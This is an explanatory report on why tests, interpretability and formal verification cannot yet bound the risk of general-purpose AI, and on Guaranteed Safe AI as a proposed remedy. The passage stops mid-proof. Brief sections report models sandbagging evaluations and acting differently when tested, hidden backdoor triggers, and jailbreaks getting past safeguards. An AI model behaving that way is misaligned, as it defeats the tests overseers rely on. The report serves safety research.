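# Why current methods cannot give quantitative safety guarantees for general-purpose AI

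## What the report found and what a quantitative guarantee is

General-purpose AI is AI that can perform, or that developers can adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the most familiar kind. A quantitative safety guarantee for such a system would be a justified upper limit on the probability of a stated harm, under stated assumptions. For example, a developer might want to promise that the system will explain how to make a nerve agent in fewer than one conversation in a million. Some nuclear regulators require numbers of roughly this kind, and reactor operators produce them, but no AI developer can yet do so.

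The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) presents that conclusion on behalf of 96 experts. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the project, which grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation) nominated its advisory panel. The experts summarised the evidence available up to 5 December 2024 and recommended no policies. They said they disagreed on questions "minor and major", which lends some weight to the statements whose wording they could agree on.

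### An estimate, a bound and a proof

Bengio defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm that arises from developing, deploying or using AI. People can estimate the probability of a harm, such as a chatbot giving dangerous instructions, in several ways, and some of these estimates deserve more trust than others.

A risk estimate is a best guess. Suppose testers send the chatbot 1,000 dangerous requests and it answers two of them. They estimate a failure rate of 0.2 per cent, though the true rate could easily be double that, and then judge how bad each failure would be. An estimate can also rest on expert judgement alone. Neither kind of estimate is necessarily an upper limit on the risk.

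A statistical bound is an upper limit with a stated level of confidence. Suppose the testers draw $n$ requests at random from all the requests that the chatbot will meet in use, and it answers every one safely. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 answers with no dangerous ones among them, the testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent. This guarantee is real but modest, since it still allows up to 30,000 dangerous answers in 100 million requests. It also holds only if later requests come from the same population as the test requests and the graders can recognise a dangerous answer.

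A formal proof covers every case and involves no sampling. Write $f$ for the chatbot, $X$ for the set of possible requests and $D$ for the set of dangerous answers. The proof would have to establish that

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad f(x) \notin D.$$

Nobody could do this by trying the requests one at a time, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments can receive $10^{100}$ requests that are only twenty fragments long. The prover has to reason about the structure of $f$. Someone must also write down exactly which answers belong in $D$. The result applies to the mathematical description of the system, which may differ from the system as it runs.

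A quantitative guarantee can rest on a statistical bound or on a proof, including a proof that the probability of harm stays below some figure in a probabilistic mathematical model. Even a careful estimate is not enough, because it doesn't put an upper limit on the risk.

### How a reactor gets its number

The experts were comparing AI with older industries. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software have to show that their products stay within a maximum risk set by a regulator. Bengio reports that some nuclear regulators require operators to produce a probabilistic risk assessment, which computes the probability of an accident from the failure rates of parts and the ways failures combine. These regulators also require operators to keep that probability below a threshold.

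One tool for this is the fault tree, in which the analyst starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The table below uses hypothetical figures for a plant accident that releases radioactive material beyond the site. Each probability is conditional on the failures listed above it having already happened.

| Failure | Assumed figure |
|---|---|
| The plant loses power from the grid | 0.1 per year |
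| A backup diesel generator fails to start (there are two) | 0.02 each |
| The steam-driven cooling pump fails | 0.05 |
| The containment building leaks | 0.1 |

A release requires all of these failures together, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If the two generators fail independently, both fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The probability of a release is then 0.1 × 0.0004 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 2 in 10 million per year. The plant passes because this is below the limit of one in a million per year.

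Suppose an inspector notices that both generators are in the same basement, and that when the grid fails there is a 0.002 chance that a flood has also disabled them both. The analyst adds this to the earlier probability of losing both generators, which is nearly exact for numbers this small, and gets 0.0024. The total risk rises sixfold, to 1.2 in a million, and the plant no longer meets the requirement. If the operator moves one generator uphill, the flood can no longer disable both, and the plant passes again. The calculation shows how particular design choices affect the risk, and an outsider can dispute any step of it.

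Bengio (2024), in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, gives an example of an actual limit, which requires operators to keep the estimated chance of a release beyond the plant below one in a million. The footnote gives no time period, and the figure means little without one, since one in a million per year and one in a million over a plant's lifetime are very different demands. Bengio sees the method's advantage as political as much as technical, because a publicly accountable body decides how much risk is acceptable, and does so in terms that the public and outside experts can read.

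The reactor number is an estimate to be compared with a limit, and it is only as reliable as the list of failures it is based on, as the basement example shows. Safety engineers have long pointed out that accidents can come from interactions between parts, people and organisations even when no single component has broken. So the standard that general-purpose AI fails to meet is an estimate with stated assumptions and a long engineering record behind many of its inputs, which is well short of certainty.

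### The wording of the finding

The finding appears in four parts of the January 2025 report, in wordings of different strength.

The executive summary makes the broadest claim, that even the best approaches often fall well short and offer "no quantitative risk estimation or guarantees" of the kind that other safety-critical fields have. This is best read as saying that AI has no estimates of the quality that a reactor operator can produce, although taken literally it denies that any estimates exist. The report's chapter on risk assessment describes how evaluators run a battery of tests on a model and translate the results into quantitative estimates of risk. According to that chapter, nobody has fully validated a way of doing this.

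Section 3.2.1, on technical challenges, has the blunter statement that "it is not yet possible to provide even approximate safety guarantees". The experts connected this with how little developers understand about the inner workings of their models, and added that computer scientists cannot give guarantees of the form "System X will not do Y". A guarantee of that form sets a ceiling of zero on failures, which many industries would not offer either. The statement about approximate guarantees is much broader, because on its natural reading it also rules out a loose ceiling, such as one failure in a hundred.

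In section 3.3, the experts discussed the evaluation methods in use, from standard tests to long-term studies of a system's effects. They wrote that these methods do not provide "generalisable guarantees or assurances surrounding the likelihood and severity" of harms. Testers who collect 10,000 harmless answers can put a bound on the rate of harmful ones, but that bound covers only the population of requests they sampled and does not generalise when users start sending other kinds.

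The most explicit statement of this finding is in a list of evidence gaps in section 3.4.1, on training. According to Bengio, no viable technical approach exists for rigorously quantifying the risk of unforeseen failures in large general-purpose systems. Researchers are working on probabilistic guarantees, but "there is no practical technique to obtain even approximate guarantees yet". Provably safe designs remain theoretical and would need significant technological advances, and perhaps a different architecture from current systems. The experts concluded that, for now, safety work has to concentrate on finding failures and responding to them before they cause unacceptable harm.

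The experts wrote "yet" to leave open the possibility that quantitative guarantees will be achieved later. They said modern systems "may be too complex" for tractable guarantees, but they did not claim to know that. The finding does not imply that the risk is high, because a system could be very safe even if its developer cannot show how safe. It also does not apply to all AI. Bengio notes in the interim report that for a narrow system such as a spam filter, engineers can measure the likelihood of a false alarm with relatively high confidence.

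### From May 2024 to July 2026

The interim report, the work of 75 experts, came out in May 2024 and already stated the core finding that "no currently known method provides strong assurances or guarantees against harm" from general-purpose AI. Bengio added that it was not yet clear how to obtain quantitative guarantees. Eight months later, the full report described one candidate route in some detail. This design combines a specification of acceptable outcomes, a model of the world and a verifier, but the report gave no working example for a general-purpose system.

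A second edition followed in February 2026, with guidance from more than 100 experts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet quantifiable reliability thresholds. They write that computer scientists "cannot yet provide robust, quantifiable assurances" that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours, or even that they will consistently complete tasks correctly. This claim is slightly weaker than "not even approximate", because it allows for quantifiable assurances that are not robust. The same edition lists probabilistic risk assessment, the kind of calculation used for reactors, among the methods that researchers have adapted for advanced AI, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues do not credit it with producing a robust, quantifiable assurance.

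The most recent statement comes from the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a list of research priorities that more than 100 contributors from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society drew up after a meeting in May 2026. It says techniques that put quantitative bounds on a system's behaviour could provide assurances like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. With current models and methods, these techniques cannot give strong assurances about the most capable systems, although further work may change that. The Singapore Consensus also says that established evaluation methods cannot deliver high-confidence estimates of a model's worst-case risks.

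These documents are not independent sources, because several of the same people worked on them. Bengio chaired the interim report and both editions, and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. He also co-wrote the 2024 paper that proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, the main research programme for producing the missing guarantees. David Dalrymple, of the British government's Advanced Research + Invention Agency, and Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote that paper too, and both were senior advisers to the January 2025 report. Russell also advised on the 2026 edition, which does not list Dalrymple as an adviser. Max Tegmark, another co-author of the paper, sits on the Singapore committee with Bengio and Russell.

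People who hope to fill a gap have a reason to describe it as wide. But they have an equally good reason to describe their own solution as close, and the report Bengio chaired calls that solution theoretical. Reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, whose products the finding concerns, also commented on the January 2025 text. The overlap between the people reporting the gap and the people proposing to fill it is a weak reason to doubt the finding, which a single developer could refute by producing a defensible number. It is still a reason to examine the argument behind the finding instead of relying on how many documents repeat it.

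The missing numbers affect how companies decide what to release. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a document that sets out how a developer will evaluate and control its most advanced models. Bengio and colleagues observe in the second edition that these frameworks, unlike the rules for aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. In the versions they compare, OpenAI and Anthropic describe levels of risk without specifying how probable the harm has to be. OpenAI's "High" tier covers models that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Anthropic's third safety level covers "substantially increased" risk of catastrophic misuse.

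Two companies in the comparison, xAI and Magic, do set numerical thresholds, but the numbers are scores on benchmarks, which are standardised tests of what a model can do. A benchmark score is not a probability of harm. To estimate that probability, an analyst would also need to know how many people will try to misuse the model, how often the safeguards will fail, and how often an attempt that gets past them will succeed. Those figures are missing. The developer then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for anyone to validate that decision before the model's release.

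## Why tests and inspection do not bound the risk of a general-purpose model

A developer can infer an upper limit on the probability of harm from a model's responses to many requests, or work out how the model produces its answers and show that it cannot produce dangerous ones. Reactor operators combine the two methods by counting how often pumps fail and then using the plant's design to calculate the consequences. Bengio gives reasons to think that neither method is good enough yet for general-purpose AI.

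### What a clean run of tests can establish

The 95 per cent limit derived earlier, about $3/n$ after $n$ tests without a failure, is called the rule of three. If a developer runs a million tests and sees no failure, the limit is three in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that deployed language models process billions of queries a day, while a typical evaluation set holds hundreds or thousands. At one billion queries a day, a limit of three in a million still allows 3,000 failures a day, and the limit from 1,000 tests without a failure allows three million. The true number may be zero in either case, but the tests cannot distinguish zero from the number the limit allows.

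To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion tests with no failures and a grading method that almost never misses a bad answer. The result would cover only the version tested, so updating the model would in principle mean starting the count again. Whether 3,000 failures a day matter depends on the harm, since a company might tolerate that many rude replies but not that many sets of usable instructions for a weapon.

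### Why real use is not a random sample

The arithmetic above holds only if the test requests come from the same population as later requests. Suppose one request in ten million is of an unusual type that the model always gets wrong. A million random tests have about a 90 per cent chance of including none of that type, and the limit of three in a million will then be correct, since the true failure rate is one in ten million. But if users discover this type and it grows to one request in a thousand, the same model will fail a million times a day at a billion queries a day.

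Bengio argues that such shifts are normal for general-purpose systems, because users can type anything and keep finding uses that nobody anticipated. Testers also cannot cover the thousands of languages people speak. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting difference between how a system behaves in pre-release tests and in use an evaluation gap. In one study they cite, language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, even though their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

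A developer can narrow the gap by sampling from real traffic, for instance in a limited trial before full release. Jones and colleagues suggest this, and it is probably the best available remedy, but the sample reflects only how people used the system during the trial.

Attackers deliberately change the mix of requests a model receives. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could still get past models' safeguards about half the time, although developers' reported figures had been improving. A model that rarely fails on random requests can still fail often against someone who searches for failures, because the searcher needs to find only one.

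Tests also fail to bound the risk if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, and that in experiments some models have underperformed on evaluations, a pattern called sandbagging. Running more tests on such a model gives a tighter limit on its failure rate under test but does not limit its failure rate in deployment.

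Even a perfect count of bad answers would not measure harm. The same description of a software flaw can help one reader repair a system and another break into it. To estimate harm from a model's answers, an analyst has to make assumptions about who is asking and what they will do next, and Bengio considers such assumptions hard to justify for a technology with so many uses.

### Looking inside the model

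Besides testing an aeroplane, engineers can limit its risk by understanding its mechanism. They chose each part, know what it is for, and can calculate how the whole will behave when a part breaks. Nobody designs a language model that way. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's output matches the training data. Bengio compares what we know about the resulting model to what biologists know about growing brains.

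Developers can read every parameter of a general-purpose model, but they can't bound its risk by inspecting its parts, because the parts don't have separate jobs. An analyst of a power grid can list the generators, transformers and breakers, note which ones back up which, and combine their failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that modern AI is harder to divide into parts this way. An artificial neuron has no useful failure rate of its own, because it contributes to many different answers and the model spreads each piece of information over many neurons. They add that an AI system may find routes to failure that no analyst has mapped.

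Interpretability researchers try to recover the missing understanding. They can now identify patterns inside a network that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a particular person, a place or an error in computer code, and can sometimes change a model's behaviour by editing its internals. According to Bengio, these edits generally work only for specific kinds of behaviour and typically have side effects. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still judged the methods unreliable. Researchers often could not trace how a given input led to an output, and their techniques required major simplifying assumptions.

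Better inspection tools would not automatically produce a bound on risk. A researcher who finds the pattern through which a model refuses dangerous requests has good evidence that the pattern exists. But a bound requires showing that no other pathway leads to a dangerous answer, or that such pathways are rare by some stated measure. Finding more patterns makes that conclusion more plausible but does not establish it.

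Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement, does deal in negative claims, and researchers have applied it to neural networks. What they have mostly proved are local properties, which concern inputs close to a chosen one. For a network $f$ and an input $x$, a typical example is

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon, \quad f(x') = f(x).$$

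Here $x$ might be a photograph that the network correctly labels as a stop sign, and $\varepsilon$ the largest change allowed to any pixel. The proof shows that no change within that limit alters the label. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved related properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, over stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. Each network had 300 artificial neurons. Later tools have verified properties of image classifiers with millions of parameters, but general-purpose models have billions or trillions.

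Model size is not the only limit on verification. A proof about one photograph does not cover the next, and two requests for the same dangerous information can share hardly a word, so a proof about one request and its close variants would not cover the other. Bengio and colleagues say that verification tools allow higher-confidence assurances, but note that current methods rely on assumptions and that the resulting models rarely perform competitively.

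### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some researchers have tried to learn more from a limited number of tests. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a query 999 times in 1,000 attempts and complies once, the query's elicitation probability is about 0.001, and a tester who tries it once will almost certainly record a pass.

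Small probabilities add up over many queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent.

The forecasting method looks at how the worst query gets worse as the number of queries grows. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. The statistics of extreme values suggests that, for large $n$, the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds should lie near a straight line:

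$$\psi(n) \approx \alpha + \beta \log n.$$

The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it. In effect, it uses the increase in score from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000 to predict the score of the worst in 100,000.

To check the method, they generated large sets of queries seeking information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among as many as 90,000, for two of Anthropic's Claude models and the corresponding base models. In 72 per cent of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value. Some forecasts missed by much more, which raised the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50).

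The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. But an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence may be too low at most 5 per cent of the time, so this method gives an estimate rather than a bound. It also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same population. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to much larger deployments, but they checked it over at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries means extrapolating over six.

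In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center studied a more controlled version of the problem. They tried to estimate how often small language models with one, two and four layers would produce one particular word fragment on inputs generated by a precisely specified random process. They used about four billion random runs to establish that the true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, with which ordinary sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

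One approach, importance sampling, draws more of the inputs that are likely to trigger the output, then corrects for the oversampling. If it draws an input 1,000 times too often, it counts each hit as a thousandth of a hit. The other approach extrapolates from the model's internal values. In one version, Wu and Hilton split each internal state into two components and paired every first component with every second, turning 65,536 samples into about four billion synthetic ones. This is valid only if the components are independent, the same kind of assumption that failed for the two generators in one basement. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Importance sampling did better overall, but it depends on finding inputs that trigger the output.

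The work had not moved beyond small models by July 2026. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, again used models with one, two and four layers. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, together have a one-in-a-billion chance. The method often scored better than Wu and Hilton's pairing method when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. When it penalized underestimates much more, the pairing method could score better because it tends to overestimate.

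An estimator that errs on the high side is useful for safety, but it gives a bound only if we know how often it will underestimate. Neither method establishes that rate for a real language model. Parulekar and Liu's estimate is unbiased only to the extent that the distribution they fit matches the model's actual internal states. Their target, a single word fragment, is also far easier to define than a dangerous answer.

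### Risk models adapted from nuclear safety

Other researchers accept that they cannot derive the numbers from the model alone, so they add expert judgement. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. In each, the expected yearly damage depends on the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. If, hypothetically, 200 groups each make ten attempts a year, with a 1 per cent success rate and \$500,000 of damage per success, the expected damage is \$10 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 1.5 per cent, the expected damage rises to \$30 million a year.

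Murray and colleagues took the starting values from threat reports, past cases and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, they asked nine cybersecurity experts how the factors would change if a model reached given scores on two benchmarks of hacking tasks. The experts covered one of the nine scenarios. Language models playing the role of experts supplied estimates at larger scale, and a human reviewer checked for implausible values. The researchers then repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges and combined them into a distribution of total damage. The AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios.

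The output looks like the result of a reactor calculation, but its inputs are different. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that the distributions represent the experts' own uncertainty. The top of the range is therefore what the experts consider unlikely, and no record of past failures shows how often such judgements are too low. The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They publish the numbers so that other experts can see where they disagree, which is an advantage over a label such as "high risk".

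Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the nuclear method to cover harms to society as a whole. Their assessors trace paths from a system's capabilities to possible harms, then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in bands, typically one order of magnitude wide. The assessors choose these bands by judgement, so the upper edges are not justified limits. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that no current method can provide complete safety guarantees, and that the most dependable assurances would have to be provable.

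Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* by comparing five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance. They find that practitioners in all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. AI developers can begin to produce the estimates, but their models are too opaque for them to provide the guarantees. The paper therefore proposes using risk models now while researchers look for AI designs that people can verify.

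### Whether the model is the right place to look

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology responds to the January 2025 report from the standpoint of system safety, which treats accidents as products of technology, people and organisations acting together. On this view, a model can be reliable or unreliable, but only the whole system in which it is used can be safe. Dobbe therefore thinks the search for safety should start with that system rather than with the model.

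Dobbe uses two examples to show that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. An accurate facial recognition system is highly reliable, but it can be used to persecute people. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, yet flying remains safe because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because nobody can specify the system of use for a product that people can use for anything.

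This is a fair criticism of how the report defines safety, which is mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. It is less fair to the document as a whole, since Bengio recommends system safety engineering and repeatedly says that risk depends on context. As an objection to the finding about guarantees, it mostly supports the finding. If harm depends on users, institutions and procedures as well as on the model, a bound on harm has to cover all of them, which is harder than bounding bad answers.

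The criticism does suggest that people can use a general-purpose model safely in some settings before anyone can bound the model's own failures. Suppose a hospital uses one to suggest drug doses, and a simple conventional program blocks any dose above a fixed maximum for that drug and patient. The hospital can then limit the risk of an overdose by checking that program, however badly the model behaves. This limit covers only overdoses at that hospital. A dose that is too low would still get through, and the limit doesn't apply to the same model in a chatbot with millions of users.

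Dobbe goes further than Bengio and calls it unachievable to rule out unsafe outputs at the level of the model. The argument rests on how inscrutable and flexible present models are, so it is stronger as a claim about these models than about all future ones. Even if the argument is right, numbers about a model are still useful. An analyst needs a pump's failure rate to calculate a reactor's risk, although that rate alone does not establish that the reactor is safe.

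## How Guaranteed Safe AI is meant to produce a guarantee

The hospital's drug-dose check limits overdoses even if nobody understands the language model behind it. Guaranteed Safe AI extends this idea to problems where no simple maximum separates safe outputs from dangerous ones. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this name to a family of research proposals that share three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that checks whether the system or its output meets the specification relative to the world model and, if so, provides auditable evidence.

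With $M$ for the world model and $S$ for the specification, the result has the form

$$P_M(\text{the system violates } S) \le \varepsilon.$$

Ideally the public would settle the acceptable risk, $\varepsilon$, by collective deliberation. When nobody knows the right odds, the model may supply a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the inequality must then hold for every distribution in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling human behavior this way. The model would list what a person might do without predicting which of these they will do, and the verifier would check each possibility.

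The bound holds inside the model, so errors in the model weaken it in the real world. Suppose a controller always meets its specification in the model, and the model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step. The controller will then meet the specification in the real world for 1,000 steps with probability at least 0.999. This lower bound falls as the number of steps grows.

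### A shuttle with an opaque driver

One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car. A much narrower version, with hypothetical figures, shows how the parts fit together. A neural network chooses the speed of a shuttle on a fenced lane in a depot, where all obstacles are stationary.

The world model covers the lane, the sensors and the brakes. The sensors report an obstacle when it is 30 metres ahead, and miss at most one in a million. The shuttle then takes up to half a second to start braking, and loses at least 4 metres per second of speed every second. The brakes fall short of this for at most one obstacle in a million. At a speed of $v$ metres per second, the stopping distance in metres is therefore at most

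$$d(v) = 0.5v + \frac{v^2}{8}.$$

The specification allows a probability of at most three in a million of hitting any given obstacle. To enforce it, a small program computes $d(v)$ for every speed the network proposes and approves the speed only if $d(v)$ is 30 metres or less. The program approves 10 metres per second, at which the shuttle needs 17.5 metres to stop, but rejects 14, at which it needs 31.5. After a rejection, the shuttle keeps to its last approved speed. When the sensors report an obstacle, the shuttle brakes regardless of what the network proposes.

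In this model, the shuttle can hit an obstacle only if the sensors miss it or the brakes fall short. The chance of at least one of these failures is at most the sum of their probabilities, two in a million, which is within the limit. This bound holds even if the failures are not independent.

The model can also fail. If frost cuts the braking rate to 1 metre per second every second, a shuttle travelling at 10 metres per second needs 55 metres to stop. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check the model's assumptions during operation, and a backup controller that relies on weaker assumptions. A monitor could track the road temperature and hand over to a backup that assumes the icy braking rate. The backup would hold the shuttle to 7 metres per second, at which it needs 28 metres to stop. The monitor has to hand over before the shuttle reaches the ice.

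This result doesn't require anyone to understand the neural network, because the program checks every speed the network proposes. The framework therefore sets no conditions on how developers build the AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that a world model will often be easier to understand than the system acting in it, much as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well. However, a verifier that approved the whole network in advance, instead of checking each output, would have to analyse the network and would face the scaling problems of neural network verification.

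### From no assurance to proof

The paper grades the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The three scales are separate, so entries in the same row of this table do not correspond to one another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
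| 1 | An opaque, trained simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, compared with human-made ones | Ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logical formulas that include learned concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
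| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-drafted parts, all audited by people | Adaptive attacks that also use the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input in unlimited time |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same search, guided by internal states |
| 8 | | | A search with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
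| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The depot shuttle would have a level 3 specification and a verifier at level 9 or 10. Its world model would be at level 3 if experts audited it. Engineers can mix levels within one system, for instance by modelling sensors rigorously and social behaviour loosely. A level 5 world model suits requirements that do not depend on the surroundings, such as a program returning the correct answer for every input.

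Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. If a verifier cannot prove perfect safety, it might still prove that the probability of failure is below some figure. If it cannot do that either, it can search through possible futures and keep track of how much of the total probability it has covered. If the futures it has checked are all safe and have a combined probability of 99.99 per cent in the model, the chance of a violation in the model is at most one in 10,000.

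Levels 6 and 7 provide less because their searches would eventually cover everything, but at no known rate. Nobody can tell how far a result after a week of computing is from the truth. The paper's definition of Guaranteed Safe AI is broad enough to include some estimates of this kind, but they put no upper limit on the risk until someone can bound their error.

Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case for Guaranteed Safe AI with the limits of testing. They point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. They also cite work showing that a dishonest developer can hide a trigger in a model so that testers have no practical way to find it. They then compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but failure rates fell below 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers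 understood the theory better. The comparison shows the value of a good theory, but it doesn't establish that AI developers will find one.

The paper also predicts practical advantages. Outsiders could dispute a written specification, and rival governments could check a proof certificate without trusting whoever produced it. Developers could reuse specifications and verification tools for each new system, whereas they have to repeat a large set of tests for each one. The paper still recommends funding tests alongside proofs, because nobody knows which methods will be ready when more dangerous systems arrive. It also describes partial successes as valuable, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

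### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple set out to build the tools for this approach at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme began in mid-2024 and has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The team wanted to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. They hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. In April 2025, ARIA (2025) still planned demonstrations in fields such as energy, transport and healthcare.

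Machine learning was a large part of the plan. ARIA intended to give £18 million to one non-profit to develop AI that could help produce the models, specifications and proofs, and it paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. It cancelled this part before choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading models had been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose models would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple also said that ARIA would more likely than not have selected none of the applicants.

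Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, has since taken over the programme. In the programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she moves the £18 million to software tools. A further reason she gives for the change of direction is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections now used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

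There is a precedent for this in an earlier programme at DARPA, the US military research agency. Formally verified software on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. But the work of proving such software correct has grown steeply with its size, and Ammann hopes AI can reduce that work.

The planned toolkit would let many AI agents build models and proofs in parallel while people audit the specifications and assumptions. It would also store certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easier to check. For example, an engineer can show that a swinging pendulum with friction will come to rest by proving that its energy keeps falling. The equivalent quantity for a power grid controlled by a neural network may be too complicated to write by hand. An AI system could search for it, and a small trusted program could check the answer,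 so nobody would have to trust the system that found it.

By May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money for tools but not all the money for applications, and the programme was due to end in late 2027. Ammann describes the complete toolkit and the verified applications as goals, so the programme had not yet produced its main results. Its new direction also changes what success would prove. A verified firewall would come with a guarantee about the firewall, even if a general-purpose model wrote its code. That guarantee would not limit the chance that the same model helps someone make a nerve agent, although the tools might later help with that problem.

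### A bound that allows for not knowing which theory is true

People write or audit most of the world model in the depot example. Bengio has pursued a version in which a machine learns the world model from data. This is difficult because many theories can fit the same data but differ on whether an action is dangerous. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* how to get an upper limit on the probability of harm without knowing which theory is true.

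The method starts with a list of theories and gives each a prior weight, which is its probability before any data arrive. Bayes's rule then raises the weight of theories that predicted the data well and lowers the weight of the rest. The true theory $i^*$ has prior weight $P(i^*)$ and weight $w_t$ after $t$ observations. Chance variation in the data can lower the true theory's weight, so the proof has to bound how far that weight will fall.

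Let $p^*(z)$ be the probability that the true theory gives to the next observation $z$, and $m(z)$ the weighted average of all the theories' predictions. Bayes's rule multiplies the true theory's weight by $p^*(z)/m(z)$, and so multiplies $1/w_t$ by $m(z)/p^*(z)$. Since observations really do occur with probability $p^*(z)$, the average of this last factor is

$$\sum_{z:\,p^*(z)>0} p^*(z)\,\frac{m(z)}{p^*(z)} \le 1.$$

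On average, then, $1/w_t$ does not grow. It behaves like a gambler's money in a fair or unfavorable game, where the chance of ever reaching 20 times the initial stake is at most one in 20. More generally, for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the true theory's weight never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The next step is to rank the theories by weight and keep each one that has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and those above it. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta P(i^*)$, the true theory stays on the shortlist with probability of at least $1-\delta$. The most pessimistic theory on the shortlist then predicts at least as much harm as the true one:

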